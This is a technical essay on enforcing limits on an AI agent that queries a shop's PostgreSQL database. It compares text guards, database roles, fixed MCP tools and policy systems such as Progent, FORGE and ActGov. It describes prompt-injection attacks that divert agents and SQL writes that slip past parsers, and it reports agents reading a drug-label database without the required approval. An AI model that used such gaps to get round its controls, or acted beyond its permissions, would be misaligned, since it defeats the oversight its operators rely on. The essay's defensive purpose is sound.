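5. It updates the note on one of the orders. No row of the table covers a write in the *exposed* state, so the monitor refuses.

The second row includes the words "and writes nothing" because a single SQL statement can read customers' addresses and insert them into another table, whereas Schneider's example treats reading and sending as separate steps. Without those words, the automaton would admit the statement and only then move to *exposed*.

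The monitor also has to know which statements read `customers`, and a query can read that table through a view or a function without naming it. Schneider makes the same point about messages. A program may have many ways to send one, some of them deep in the system, and the rule holds only if its author has found them all.

Two database roles can do that work instead. The MCP server starts each conversation under a role that can write to the shop's tables but cannot read `customers`. When the agent needs customer data, the server switches to a role that can read `customers` but cannot write, and keeps that role until the conversation ends. Neither role can run a statement that both reads customer data and writes. PostgreSQL determines whether a statement reads or writes, so the server only has to track which role is in use.

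This memory must be out of the agent's reach. Schneider requires that the monitored program cannot alter the monitor's state, and PostgreSQL's read-only default does not meet that requirement. The shop should therefore use two separate logins, so that no SQL statement can switch between them. The *exposed* state must also outlast any single transaction, because the address stays in the model's context after the query ends.

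The rule blocks some harmless work. After the agent looks up an address, for example, it can't correct the price of a mug. The shop cares about where customer data ends up, but no halting monitor can enforce a limit on that exactly, so the shop uses a stricter rule that a monitor can enforce.

### Checking, monitoring and rewriting

*Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) compares three ways to enforce a policy on a program. *Static analysis* accepts or rejects the program before it runs, as an advance check on SQL does. *Execution monitoring* watches the program as it runs and intervenes before a forbidden step. *Program rewriting* changes the program before it runs so that it can't break the policy.

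| Method | Policies it can enforce exactly | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Static analysis | Those that an algorithm can decide for every program in finite time | The program stops within 100 steps |
| Execution monitoring | Also some for which an algorithm can only confirm violations | The program never writes to the part of a disk that starts the computer |
| Program rewriting | Also some for which no algorithm can confirm every violation | The program behaves as if a secret file did not exist |

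A monitor can do everything static analysis can, because it could run the same analysis when the program loads and then keep monitoring the program as it runs. This favors enforcing limits at execution, but it assumes that both methods have the same information. Hamlen and colleagues point out that if each method uses a different representation of the program, each may be able to enforce policies that the other cannot. For example, a guard in the shop's application may be able to identify the weekend cashier as the person making a request, while the database receives only the role that all staff share.

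Monitors also need a suitable way to intervene. If all a monitor can do is end the program, it can't enforce a rule that the program must never end. Hamlen and colleagues therefore define the policies that monitors can really enforce as those whose violations an algorithm can always confirm and that a rewriter could also enforce.

A rewriter must produce a program that always obeys the policy and, if the original program already obeyed it, behaves equivalently to the original. The rewriter never has to determine whether the original was harmful. In the secret-file example, it changes the program so that any listing of the directory omits the file. This prevents the program from reacting to the file, but doesn't change its behavior if it would have ignored the file.

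Row-level security works much the same way. PostgreSQL runs the policy's condition as part of the agent's query, so the north branch's agent gets a result without the other branch's orders, and nobody has to work out what the agent meant to do with them.

### The costs

Hamlen and colleagues note that a monitor may find a violation only after the program has been running for a long time, and may then have to undo part of the work. PostgreSQL refuses a plain UPDATE before it changes any rows, but a report function might calculate for ten minutes before it attempts a forbidden write, and the shop then loses those ten minutes. PostgreSQL also can't undo anything outside its own transaction. If the agent emails a customer to confirm a refund and the database then refuses to record the refund, the email has already gone out. A text guard that judges one action at a time would have the same problem,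 because it too would check the update after the email was sent.

The database can't enforce rules about steps that don't pass through it. "Send no email after reading customer data" is a safety property whose automaton has the same two states as the shop's, but the email never passes through PostgreSQL. The monitor for that rule has to run in the client or another program that handles both the query and the email.

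Permissions can also be too coarse. Schneider argued that an operating system's files and processes are crude terms for describing what a program needs, so policies often only approximate what their writers want. Databases allow more precise rules. If the shop lets its agent mark orders as shipped, a row policy can require that the old status was "packed" and the new one is "shipped". But PostgreSQL can't verify that the parcel was actually sent, and somebody has to write and maintain the policy.

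The last drawback is that a refusal may give the model little information. In the manual's example, a user named Alice may read every column of a table except the one holding passwords. When she requests the whole table, PostgreSQL returns the error "permission denied for table passwd", although she can read most of it. A model that gets this message may treat the whole table as off limits and stop, or it may try different columns until a query works. The MCP server can help by adding a list of the columns the role may read.

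A row policy hides rows from a read query without raising an error. If a manager asks the north branch's agent how many orders the whole shop has yet to send, the agent gets only the north branch's figure, with no sign that rows are missing, and may report it as the total. PostgreSQL has a setting that raises an error instead of filtering rows, which its documentation recommends for backups. The setting doesn't suit an agent that is supposed to see only part of a table, because the agent's ordinary queries would fail. A simpler solution for the shop is to tell the model in the tool's description that it can see only one branch's orders.

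## The case for giving the model fixed tools instead of free-form commands

Text checks and database limits both let the agent write any SQL. The shop could instead have a developer write the agent's queries in advance, so that the model only chooses one and fills in the blanks. The form of a call then determines its effect, because the developer has already worked out what each query does on the shop's own database. Rice's theorem doesn't rule out this review, since it concerns an algorithm that must classify every possible program, and the developer has perhaps 20 queries to check. The review stays valid until someone changes a query or a function that it calls.

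### One order by number

Suppose staff mostly ask whether an order has shipped. The developer builds a tool called `get_order` around this statement:

```sql
SELECT number, status, shipped_on FROM orders WHERE number = $1;
```

The `$1` is a *parameter*, a placeholder for a value supplied later, and a statement that contains parameters is a *parameterised query*. The model receives the tool's name, a description and one input, which must be a whole number. It writes only the input, such as `{"order_number": 1042}`.

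PostgreSQL receives the statement and the value in separate messages. It parses the statement first, and the text it parses does not contain the value, as *PostgreSQL · YeSQL* (2018) explains. This prevents *SQL injection*, an attack on websites that makes the parser treat a user's input as part of the query. If a planted note led the model to send a DELETE statement as the order number, the tool would reject it for not being a number. If order numbers were text, PostgreSQL would search for an order whose number matched that text and find none.

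A parameter can replace a value but not a table or column name, according to *postgres-sql*, a manual page for MCP Toolbox, Google's open-source MCP server for databases. A tool that can list any table needs a *template parameter*, which Toolbox inserts into the statement before PostgreSQL parses it. This makes SQL injection possible again, and the Toolbox documentation advises developers to restrict template parameters to a list of allowed values.

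The model can also supply a valid number for the wrong order. This matters little while only staff use the agent, but if the shop opened it to customers, one customer could ask about another's order. For such cases, MCP Toolbox has *authenticated parameters*, which the server fills in from the user's login and the model cannot set.

The developer can instead store the operation in the database. A function called `mark_shipped` could take an order number, check that the order is packed and change its status. If the function runs with its owner's privileges, the agent's role needs permission to call it but no write privilege on `orders`. PostgreSQL would then reject any other change that role tried to make to the table, even if a fault in the MCP server let free-form SQL through.

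### Microsoft's and Google's versions

Microsoft's *Introducing SQL MCP Server* (2026) describes a server with seven tools. Four create, read, update and delete records, and the others calculate totals, run stored procedures and list what is available. A query builder, rather than the model, turns each call into SQL, and the same call always produces the same statement. An administrator chooses which tables, views and procedures the server exposes and what each role may do with them, down to single fields. None of the tools can create or alter a table.

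Fixed tools don't restrict the agent much by themselves. All seven are on by default, including `delete_record`, and Microsoft's simplified setup example gives anonymous users every permission on a table of customers. The shop would have to set narrower permissions or turn some tools off. It could also turn off all seven and offer selected stored procedures as tools.

Google's *MCP Toolbox for Databases* (2026) provides general tools such as `execute_sql` for developers exploring a database, and lets them define narrow tools such as `get_order` for agents in production. Google considers the general tools typically safe only while a developer is involved, and calls letting a model run arbitrary queries in production "highly dangerous".

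### Rules for each call

A fixed tool determines what a call does, but the call may still be wrong for the task. The shop might give its agent a `send_email` tool for shipping notices, and a planted instruction could make the agent use it to send customers' details to a stranger. Several research systems therefore check each call against a policy before it runs.

In *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), an early system of this kind, a policy is a list of rules. Each rule allows or forbids one tool when its arguments meet certain conditions. For example, a rule can allow `send_email` only to a particular address. Forbidding rules take precedence, and Progent blocks any call that no rule allows. A policy loose enough for every task would allow many attacks, so a language model writes a separate policy for each task and proposes changes as the agent learns more.

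A planted instruction could mislead that model too. Progent therefore compares each proposed policy with the current one, using an *SMT solver*, a program that works out whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once. If the proposed policy allows only calls that the current policy already allows, the change takes effect automatically. Otherwise, it needs approval.

Shi, He and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do banking, messaging, travel and office tasks while encountering planted instructions meant to divert them. GPT-4o ran the agent and wrote the policies. The researchers had every proposed expansion approved, to imitate a careless user. The attack success rate still fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, and the agent completed about as many tasks. With the first policy and no updates, the rate fell to 2.5%. Only 6% of updates were expansions, and when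 a person reviewed those and the first policy, no attack succeeded. On a second benchmark, ASB, the attack success rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%.

### Rules about what influenced a call

Progent's rules cover a tool's name and arguments, so they cannot directly express "send no email after reading customer data". FORGE, which Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, describe, can. It records messages, tool calls and results in a graph, and links each event to the later events it may have influenced. Users write rules in Datalog, a language for deriving facts from other facts. The shop's rule could be:

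```
Exposed(e) :- ReadsCustomers(e).
Exposed(e) :- DependsOn(e, f), Exposed(f).
Deny(a)    :- SendsEmail(a), Exposed(a).
```

The symbol `:-` means "if". The first line marks every event that reads customer data, the second passes the mark to whatever depends on a marked event, and the third blocks any marked email. Datalog always reaches a definite answer on a finite set of facts. The median check took less than a millisecond in tests with up to 32 agents at once.

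FORGE treats each message a model writes as dependent on everything in that model's context. In a single conversation, this rule would block every email after an address lookup, just as a two-state monitor would. The graph is more selective when several agents work separately, because an agent that never received the address can still send email.

Palumbo and colleagues also used AgentDojo. They tested GPT-4o on 97 ordinary tasks and in 949 attacked runs, and repeated the whole set five times. In all the setups below, a simple defence built into AgentDojo showed the agent the user's request again after each batch of tool results.

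| Added defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 14.1% |
| A model picks the permitted tools at the start | 73.4% | 3.1% |
| FORGE, with rules on who requested an action and where its target came from | 62.5% | 0.9% |
| FORGE, with no consequential calls after untrusted content | 33.2% | 0.6% |

A plain list of permitted tools provided most of the security. The better FORGE policy stopped a further 2.2% of attacks, but the agent's completion rate on ordinary tasks was 11 percentage points lower.

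FORGE did better where an organisation already had written rules. τ²-Bench simulates customer service at an airline and a retailer, and Palumbo and colleagues translated both companies' policies into Datalog. Three models attempted 164 tasks four times each, with and without FORGE. With FORGE, average success rose from 74.7% to 81.5% on the airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on the retail ones. When FORGE refuses a call, it returns the reason, so the agent can correct its mistake. In another test, a team of agents needed approval before reading a US drug-label database. Without FORGE, they read it 40 times without approval in 15 trials. With FORGE, all 40 of their unapproved attempts were blocked, and the agents then registered for approval and tried again. Their conclusions were correct in every trial, with or without FORGE.

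These guarantees hold only if every relevant action passes through FORGE and the facts it receives are accurate. For example, a tool that opens its own network connection can bypass FORGE.

### Checking the policy before anyone uses it

*ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses a solver before deployment instead of during each task. It summarises every proposed call in a *record*, which has a fixed set of fields and a finite list of values for each. The fields show, for example, whether the task permits the tool, where an argument came from, and whether the user still has to approve something. A language model drafts the policy, and the solver searches all possible records for any that would make the policy break a stated safety requirement. If it finds one, the policy goes back for revision.

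The proof applies to the records, which may not match what happened. ActGov computes some fields from the system's state, but a language model fills in those that require reading text. If that model wrongly records that an email address came from the user, a proven policy may still allow the email.

Zhang and colleagues built ActGov's policies from half of the attack cases in AgentDojo and in AgentDyn, a newer benchmark whose legitimate tasks often depend on instructions from third parties. GPT-5.5 drafted the policies over ten rounds, with human review. On the other half of AgentDyn, across four models, the attack success rate fell from 3.6–11.1% to at most 0.7%. Agents completed 43–67% of ordinary tasks with ActGov, compared with 47–77% when undefended. With Progent they completed 3–22%, though Progent's policies, unlike ActGov's, had not been developed on cases from the same benchmark.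 On AgentDojo, one of the four models completed more ordinary tasks with Progent than with ActGov.

Attack success rates are comparable only within each paper. On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks on undefended agents succeeded in the Progent tests, 25.2% in the FORGE tests and 3–7% in the ActGov tests.

### Requests nobody foresaw

The main objection to fixed tools is that agents are useful because they can combine operations in ways nobody planned. If a manager asks which customers bought a mug in spring and nothing since, `get_order` won't help. A developer could write a tool for that question, but a different question next week would need another tool.

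ActGov's results show how large the loss can be. Zhang and colleagues tested policies built for one benchmark on the other, with DeepSeek-v4-pro as the agent. The table shows the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed.

| Tested on | No defence | Policy built for this benchmark | Policy built for the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDyn | 76.7% | 60.0% | 10.0% |
| AgentDojo | 87.8% | 75.5% | 22.4% |

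No attacks succeeded under the unfamiliar policies, but the agent could do little of its real work.

Developers often add a general tool for tasks their fixed tools don't cover. DBHub, for example, offers custom tools alongside its own `execute_sql`. Google Cloud's hosted server for its Cloud SQL databases has an `execute_sql` tool that accepts any valid SQL as a string, including commands that change permissions. The call has a fixed form, but the tool's name doesn't show what the SQL will do, so a policy that checks the call's effect must again check free-form SQL.

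Microsoft accepts the loss of flexibility that comes with fixed tools. It deliberately excludes model-written SQL from its server, reasoning that the complex queries people most want from a model are also the most likely to contain subtle errors. Microsoft gives no error rates, and its argument is more about wrong answers than harmful actions. The server's general record tools recover some flexibility, since an agent can total the orders in an exposed table without a developer having written that query.

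Other suppliers keep a general tool but limit who can use it. Oracle's *Prebuilt and Custom Tools* lists its free-form SQL tool under an operator role, while ordinary users can run stored reports by supplying an ID and some values. Arcade's company blog post *Designing SQL Tools for AI Agents* separates *operational* tools, which have defined uses and may change data, from *exploratory* tools for open-ended reporting.

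The shop could follow Arcade's division by making every write a fixed tool and letting an analyst's agent compose its own SELECT queries. It would still have to prevent those queries from writing and limit what they can read. Google Cloud's `execute_sql_readonly` runs with the privileges of the logged-in database user, so the database's permissions still apply.

### When a tool's description is wrong

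A policy that allows a tool by name relies on the name and description matching the code. The shop's developer can check this for `get_order` by reading one statement. When a server comes from another company, the model sees only each tool's name, description and inputs, and the person writing the policy may see no more.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, compared descriptions with code for 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers. They asked a language model whether each tool's description matched its code, separately asked it to look for a mismatch, and used a further prompt to settle any disagreement. They found mismatches in 9.93% of the tools, most of them from a small fraction of the servers. Many of the descriptions overstated what the tool could do, which is more likely to waste an agent's time than to cause damage. Undeclared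 side effects are a greater danger for a policy. In one illustration, a weather tool also saves the user's city and reports the query to an analytics service.

Such gaps affect all three policy systems. Most of Progent's remaining failures on ASB involved attack tools with names and descriptions much like those of legitimate ones. Shi, He and colleagues doubted that even a person could tell them apart without knowing which tools to trust. ActGov drafts its policies partly from tool specifications, and FORGE's email rule works only if someone has correctly identified every tool that can send email.

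A tool's own description, like the read-only label in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), can't guarantee what the tool does. MCP's maintainers suggest putting guarantees in the authorization layer, the transport or the runtime. Suppose the shop connects its agent to a courier's server and allows the `track_parcel` tool because its name suggests that it only reads data. A policy that checks the name won't stop the courier's code from storing whatever the agent sends. But if the agent runs under a database role that cannot read `customers`, it has no addresses from that table to send.

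## Whether a query's text shows what it will change

An SQL query's text may not show what the query will change, just as the name of the courier's `track_parcel` tool didn't show what its code did. The case for text checks and the case for database limits first conflict on this point. If a query's text always showed its effect, a good parser could find every write, and the shop would only need a better guard. Otherwise, some writes will get past any parser.

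Two kinds of query look like reads but change data. The first kind contains a write after its first word, which a full parse finds. The second kind calls a function that writes. Its text names the function but doesn't include the function's code, which the database stores separately, so even a better parser can't find the write in the query.

### A price rise inside a query that returns rows

A *writable CTE* is an INSERT, UPDATE, DELETE or MERGE in the WITH clause of a larger query, whose main statement can still be a SELECT. The feature is not new. Lane (2011), in *pgsql*, a message to the project's list of code changes, records its addition to the PostgreSQL manual. Crunchy Data's *WITH Queries (Common Table Expressions)*, a copy of the current chapter's version 17 text, has an example that would suit the shop's own table. Slightly adapted, it reads:

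```sql
WITH t AS (
    UPDATE products SET price = 1.05 * price
    RETURNING name, price
)
SELECT name, price FROM products;
```

The UPDATE raises every price by 5%. Its RETURNING clause outputs the changed rows, which the rest of the query can read as `t`. In this version, the main SELECT reads from `products` instead of `t`.

Suppose the blue mug costs 12.00 before the query runs. The query raises the price to 12.60 but returns 12.00, because PostgreSQL runs both parts against the same *snapshot*, a fixed view of the data from before the change, so the SELECT reads the old price. If the last line were `SELECT * FROM t`, the query would return 12.60, because RETURNING is the only way for one part of the query to pass its changes to another. PostgreSQL runs the parts concurrently and the order of their updates is unpredictable, but the shared snapshot reduces the effect of that order on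 the result.

A staff member who looked only at the answer would therefore see the old prices and have no reason to suspect a change. The row count wouldn't reveal the change either, since PostgreSQL counts only the rows that the main statement handled.

The UPDATE also runs to completion even if nothing uses its output. For a SELECT in a WITH clause, by contrast, PostgreSQL computes only as many rows as the main query fetches. If `t` were a SELECT over 400 products and the main query ended in `LIMIT 1`, PostgreSQL might compute a single row, but the UPDATE raises all 400 prices. It raises them even without RETURNING, when the rest of the query can't refer to `t`.

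PostgreSQL's *SELECT* (2025) guarantees that a write inside a WITH item happens "once and only once". The NOT MATERIALIZED option lets PostgreSQL merge a WITH item into the main query and compute it several times, but PostgreSQL ignores the option if the item writes data.

### Why PostgreSQL allows these writes only at the top level

A *subquery* is a query inside another one, for instance in its WHERE condition. PostgreSQL doesn't allow an UPDATE in a subquery. Lane (2024), in *Re: Question on doc for RETURNING clause*, explained that this is because there is "a lot of squishiness" about when the database evaluates a subquery, whether the evaluation finishes, and whether it happens more than once.

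Evaluating a subquery more than once only slows a read, but it can change the result of a write. If the 5% rise were in a subquery and PostgreSQL evaluated it three times, the blue mug's price would go from 12.00 to 13.89. A faster plan for the same query might evaluate it once, or never. WITH has tighter rules, so the developers could require exactly one evaluation there, and Lane doubted that they would reconsider the ban on writes in subqueries.

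A subquery can have its own WITH clause, which would bring the same uncertainty back, so PostgreSQL accepts a writable CTE only in the WITH clause of the outermost statement. In another of the manual's examples, a DELETE in a WITH clause removes a month's products and the main INSERT statement adds them to a log table. The WITH clause has to belong to the INSERT rather than to the SELECT inside it, because the INSERT is the outermost statement.

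Views have a similar restriction. PostgreSQL returns an error when someone tries to define a view that contains a writable CTE (a developer quotes the error in the mailing-list thread that begins with Nancarrow, *Bug in query rewriter*). This matters for a guard because the database replaces a view's name with the stored query only after parsing. If views could contain writable CTEs, `SELECT * FROM low_stock` might gain one after the guard had approved it. Because they can't, any writable CTE in the agent's query is in the text that the guard receives, and it can be in only one place.

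### What a full parse finds

Testing a query's first word can't detect a writable CTE. DBHub's test in early 2026 allowed queries that start with WITH, as every writable CTE does. Skipping the WITH clause and testing the main statement's first word wouldn't help, because that word can be SELECT, as it is in the manual's example.

A parser can easily find a write in a query's WITH clause. PostgreSQL's own code, reproduced in its test-coverage report *LCOV* (2026), checks whether each item in the clause is a SELECT. If one isn't, the code marks the whole query as containing a write. The check depends only on each item's grammatical type and needs no database lookup, so a guard that uses a copy of the parser, such as libpg_query, can do the same.

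Being a small allowlist has helped this check stay correct. In January 2024, Lane wrote that PostgreSQL did not yet allow MERGE in a WITH clause, but version 17 allowed it. A guard that searched WITH clauses only for INSERT, UPDATE and DELETE would have missed the new form, while one that refused anything except SELECT would have caught it. PostgreSQL reached version 19 on 19 November 2026, and the source for the next version still has the check.

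The mark has to stay with the query through the later stages. In 2021, Nancarrow reported that PostgreSQL could lose it when a table had a stored rule that replaced an INSERT with a SELECT. PostgreSQL could then try to run the rewritten query in several processes at once, which it doesn't support for writes, and the query failed with an error rather than making an unwanted write. Lane committed a fix but decided to withdraw it after noticing that a rule that replaced one INSERT with another could put the write in a position that the parser would have rejected. The reported fault doesn't affect a guard that parses the original text, but a guard that relied on the database's internal mark would have had the wrong answer.

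Three other forms belong with writable CTEs because their text shows what they do.

**SELECT INTO.** `SELECT name, price INTO old_prices FROM products` creates and fills a table called `old_prices` and returns no rows to the client. PostgreSQL's *SELECT INTO* describes this usage as historical and recommends CREATE TABLE AS for new code. The parse tree has only a SELECT with an INTO clause attached, so a guard that checks that every statement is a SELECT also has to look for that clause. It also has to know where the text will run, because in PL/pgSQL, PostgreSQL's own language for writing functions, INTO puts a result into a variable and creates no table.

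`EXPLAIN ANALYZE` runs the statement it describes. According to Crunchy Data's copy of the manual page *EXPLAIN*, the database discards any rows a `SELECT` would have returned, but other side effects happen as usual. The page suggests running the command in a transaction and rolling it back if the data must not change. The option can also take a value, and with `ANALYZE false` the statement doesn't run. A check that searches for the keyword `ANALYZE` would refuse this harmless form, but one that parses the query can read the value.

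**SELECT FOR UPDATE** reads rows and locks them, so other users' updates to those rows have to wait. PostgreSQL requires the UPDATE privilege on at least one column of each table involved, so an agent whose role has only SELECT can't use it. Whether a lock counts as a write depends on how the organization defines "read-only", but a parser can detect the statement either way.

A query's text can show that it writes data without showing how much it will change. The manual's UPDATE has no condition and affects every product, but with `WHERE stock < 10` it might affect 3 products or 300. If two parts of a query update the same row, PostgreSQL makes only one of the changes, and according to the manual it is hard and sometimes impossible to predict which. This doesn't matter if a guard refuses all writes. But if the shop wanted to allow small price corrections and refuse large ones, it couldn't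 tell them apart from the text alone.

### A function call contains only a name

Suppose `products` has a column called `reorder`, and a developer wrote this function years ago for the shop's stock page:

```sql
CREATE FUNCTION stock_report() RETURNS SETOF products
LANGUAGE sql AS $$
  UPDATE products SET reorder = true
  WHERE stock < 10
  RETURNING *;
$$;
```

The function `stock_report()` lists every product with fewer than 10 units left and marks each one for reordering, which was convenient for the person who used the page each morning. When a member of staff asks the agent which mugs are about to run out, the agent picks the function because of its name and sends `SELECT name, stock FROM stock_report()`. The agent's answer is correct, but the query also marks products for reordering, so the supplier may receive an order that nobody meant to place.

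The parse tree for the agent's query has one SELECT, two columns and a function call. The function contains an UPDATE, but the parse tree doesn't show it. If the developer deleted the UPDATE from the function, the same query would only read data.

An ordinary SELECT can also write to the database by calling a built-in function such as `setval`, which sets the counter that supplies numbers such as the next order number. Crunchy Data's *CREATE FUNCTION*, from the version 16 manual, uses `setval` as its example of a function with side effects.

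A guard could connect to the database, fetch the definition of `stock_report` and parse that. In this case it would find the UPDATE. But the approach soon becomes difficult:

- PostgreSQL allows several functions to share a name if they take different types of input. The guard must work out which one the query calls, as the database does.
- When a function's body is a quoted string, PostgreSQL parses it each time it runs. A table name in the body may then refer to a different table from the one the guard found.
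- A function written in C is a compiled file, and there is no SQL to parse.
- The owner can replace the definition at any time without changing the function's name or the permissions on it. An approval of the old definition then covers code that nobody has reviewed.

And for functions with loops and conditions, Rice's theorem rules out a method that always gives the right answer.

A query can also run a function that it doesn't name. If `low_stock` is a view that reads from `stock_report()`, then `SELECT name FROM low_stock` runs the UPDATE, although its text contains no function call. PostgreSQL's *Function Security* warns that functions, triggers and row-level security policies let one user add code that another may run unintentionally. Its main advice is to tightly control who can define such objects, and otherwise to write queries that refer only to objects with trusted owners. A guard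 therefore needs a list of the tables and views that a query may read, as well as the functions it may call.

In PostgreSQL, even operators call functions. Adding two whole numbers, for example, calls the function that performs the addition. Users can define their own operators, so a strict function allowlist needs to cover operators too.

#### How often the function runs

The text of a writable CTE at least shows that the write will happen once, but when a function does the writing, even that can depend on the plan. In June, Reshke (2026), in *PostgreSQL select-only CTE removal is too aggressive?*, gave an example in which a WITH clause called a function that inserts a row, but the main query never used the clause's output. PostgreSQL's plan left out the call, so the row would not be inserted. Reshke suggested that the manual should mention this. Lane (2026), in a reply, saw this as a direct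 consequence of the existing rule, since the database doesn't run the clause when the main query uses none of its output.

A query may call a data-writing function once for every row. If the agent asked for each product's name together with the result of a function that logs the lookup, the query would add 400 log entries for a table of 400 products. A guard has to treat any function in the query as one that may run, perhaps many times.

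### Labels that promise not to write

PostgreSQL stores a label with every function that appears to solve the guard's problem. begriffs' *Function Volatility Categories*, a copy of the version 18 manual page, defines the three choices:

- A VOLATILE function can do anything, including modify the database.
- A STABLE function cannot modify the database, and within one statement it gives the same result whenever it gets the same input.
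- An IMMUTABLE function cannot modify the database, and it always gives the same result for the same input.

The labels exist to make queries faster. If a condition contains `2 + 2`, PostgreSQL can replace it with 4 while planning, because the function that adds whole numbers is IMMUTABLE. It can also combine several calls to a STABLE function into one. It does neither with a VOLATILE function, because skipping a call might skip an effect. The planner relies on the function's author to choose the correct label, and the default is VOLATILE.

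The shop's guard could look up the label and refuse any query that calls a VOLATILE function. That would stop `stock_report`, which is VOLATILE by default because its definition has no label. But it would also stop `random()` and `timeofday()`, which are VOLATILE only because their results can change within a query. It would also stop every harmless function whose author never set a label, and an old database may have many of those.

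The guard would also allow some functions that write. PostgreSQL requires that a STABLE or IMMUTABLE function contain no SQL commands other than SELECT, but the manual calls this "not a completely bulletproof test", because a SELECT in a STABLE function can call a VOLATILE function that writes. A developer might do this by accident, for example by writing a STABLE function that counts the rows of `stock_report()` without knowing that `stock_report()` changes `products`. Even if the STABLE function read `products` again afterwards, it wouldn't see the change, because it keeps using the snapshot from the start of the query.

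PostgreSQL's rule is itself a syntactic check, applied to the function's body. Like a guard's check on the agent's query, it misses a write inside a function that the checked statement calls, even though it is fairly strict about the statement itself. The patch that Winand proposed for misleading error messages shows that SQL functions with these labels go through a test called `CommandIsReadOnly`. According to a comment in the source, on another page of PostgreSQL's *LCOV*, this is "a much stricter test" than the one for read-only transactions.

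This weakness was already known around the time of version 8.0, when Lane told a user in a mailing-list reply that any function with side effects must be VOLATILE, and that PostgreSQL enforced this only "to some extent". The manual's entry on a related label, which marks functions that can run in several processes at once, notes that the system has no way to protect itself against arbitrary C code.

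The LEAKPROOF label, which only a superuser can apply, is harder to get wrong. It means that a function has no side effects and reveals nothing about its input except through its result. A guard could use the LEAKPROOF functions as an allowlist, but the list would be very short for ordinary work. A function doesn't qualify if it raises an error for some inputs and not for others, so division is excluded because it fails when the divisor is zero.

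The volatility label still helps someone drawing up an allowlist. A developer with 200 functions to review could begin with the STABLE and IMMUTABLE ones, which are more likely to be harmless, and check what each one calls.

### Functions that run with their owner's privileges

Even if the guard can't tell what `stock_report` does, the role's privileges may block its changes. A function normally runs with its caller's privileges, a setting called SECURITY INVOKER. The shop's agent has SELECT on `products` but not UPDATE. When it calls `stock_report`, PostgreSQL starts the function but refuses the UPDATE inside it.

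A SECURITY DEFINER function runs with its owner's privileges rather than its caller's. The manual's example, `check_password`, checks a user name and password against a table of passwords and returns true or false. Its callers don't need permission to read the table. The shop's `mark_shipped` function would rely on the same feature.

A SECURITY DEFINER function exists to do something its caller can't do alone, so it makes an exception to the caller's limits. If `stock_report` were such a function and its owner could update `products`, the agent's call would succeed and the products would be marked for reordering. The agent's query would look the same, because the choice between INVOKER and DEFINER is in the function's definition.

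The agent doesn't need special permission to call the function. By default, PostgreSQL grants PUBLIC, meaning every role, the right to execute any new function. The five statements that set up the shop's agent, following AWS's advice, grant it no rights on functions, but it can still call most of them. The last statement, which makes sessions read-only by default, would block the write as long as the session stayed read-only.

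To close this gap, the owner has to take the right away from PUBLIC and grant it to particular roles:

```sql
BEGIN;
CREATE FUNCTION mark_shipped(order_number integer) ... SECURITY DEFINER ...;
REVOKE ALL ON FUNCTION mark_shipped(integer) FROM PUBLIC;
GRANT EXECUTE ON FUNCTION mark_shipped(integer) TO dispatch_agent;
COMMIT;
```

The manual recommends doing all of this in one transaction, so that there is never a moment when everyone can call the function. It also recommends setting a fixed list of schemas in which the function looks up names. Otherwise, a reference to `orders` in the function's body might resolve to a different table of that name, created by a malicious user.

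Revoking the right to run one new function is easy. In an older database, the owner first has to find every SECURITY DEFINER function and decide who needs each one. One query can list them, because the database records the setting for every function, but somebody still has to read what they do.

### Four queries and six checks

The differences between the checks are clearest when all of them face the same queries:

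1. **Plain read:** `SELECT name, price FROM products`
2. **Plain write:** `UPDATE products SET price = 1.05 * price`
3. **Writable CTE:** the manual's example, with the same UPDATE inside a WITH clause and a main SELECT
4. **Function call:** `SELECT name, stock FROM stock_report()`

The table applies when `products` is an ordinary table and the agent's role has the SELECT privilege on it. "Full parse" means checking that every statement in the parse tree is a SELECT without an INTO clause. The next row adds a list of permitted functions to that check.

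| Check | Plain read | Plain write | Writable CTE | Function call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-word test | Admits | Refuses | Admits if WITH is on its list | Admits |
| Keyword search | Admits | Refuses | Refuses | Admits |
| Full parse | Admits | Refuses | Refuses | Admits |
| Full parse with function allowlist | Admits | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses unless the function is listed |
| Read-only transaction | Admits | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses when the function tries to write |
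| SELECT-only role | Admits | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses if INVOKER, usually admits if DEFINER |

**The plain read** passes every check, but small changes would alter some of the results. If the shop's database had a column called `call`, a keyword search might reject a query that read it. If the agent rounded the prices, the function allowlist would have to include `round`. The role's permissions would block the query if it read a column on which the agent had no SELECT privilege. If `products` were a view that called a function that writes data, the query would no longer be a plain read, but the first four checks would still admit it unless they also restricted which views a query could use.

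**The plain write** fails every check, for different reasons. The first-word test and the keyword search find the word UPDATE. Both parsers find an UPDATE at the top of the tree. The read-only transaction rejects it because `products` isn't a temporary table, and the role lacks the UPDATE privilege. If agents sent only queries like these two, the choice of check would hardly matter.

The writable CTE passes a first-word test that accepts WITH. Removing WITH from the accepted words would block it, but would also block every harmless query that starts with WITH, including the manual's example of finding the best-selling regions. The keyword search is cruder, but it works better here because it finds UPDATE anywhere in the text.

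The two parsers reject the query only if they examine the whole parse tree. A guard that parses the query but checks only the type of the main statement identifies it as a SELECT and makes the same mistake as the first-word test, while using more computation.

The read-only transaction's check doesn't depend on which statement is the main one. The code in Winand's patch checks the tables that the query needs permission to write and refuses the command if any of them isn't temporary. PostgreSQL also requires the role to have the UPDATE privilege on `products` for any query that updates it, wherever the UPDATE appears.

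**The function call** passes the first three checks because its text looks like a read. The keyword search might have caught it if the developer had named the function `update_stock` and the guard matched parts of words, but such a guard would also block reads of a column named `updated_at`. Replacing the first-word test with a full parse improves the result for the writable CTE but not for this query.

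The function allowlist blocks the call as long as nobody has listed `stock_report`. It doesn't check whether the function writes, so it would also block a harmless report that nobody had listed. The protection therefore depends on the person who compiled the list. Someone in a hurry might well approve `stock_report` because of its name, without reading the definition.

In a read-only transaction, PostgreSQL runs the function until it reaches the UPDATE and then rejects the UPDATE, no matter whose privileges the function uses. This works only while the session stays in read-only mode, which the agent can leave if the mode is only a default. A few functions have also had effects that the read-only rules didn't cover.

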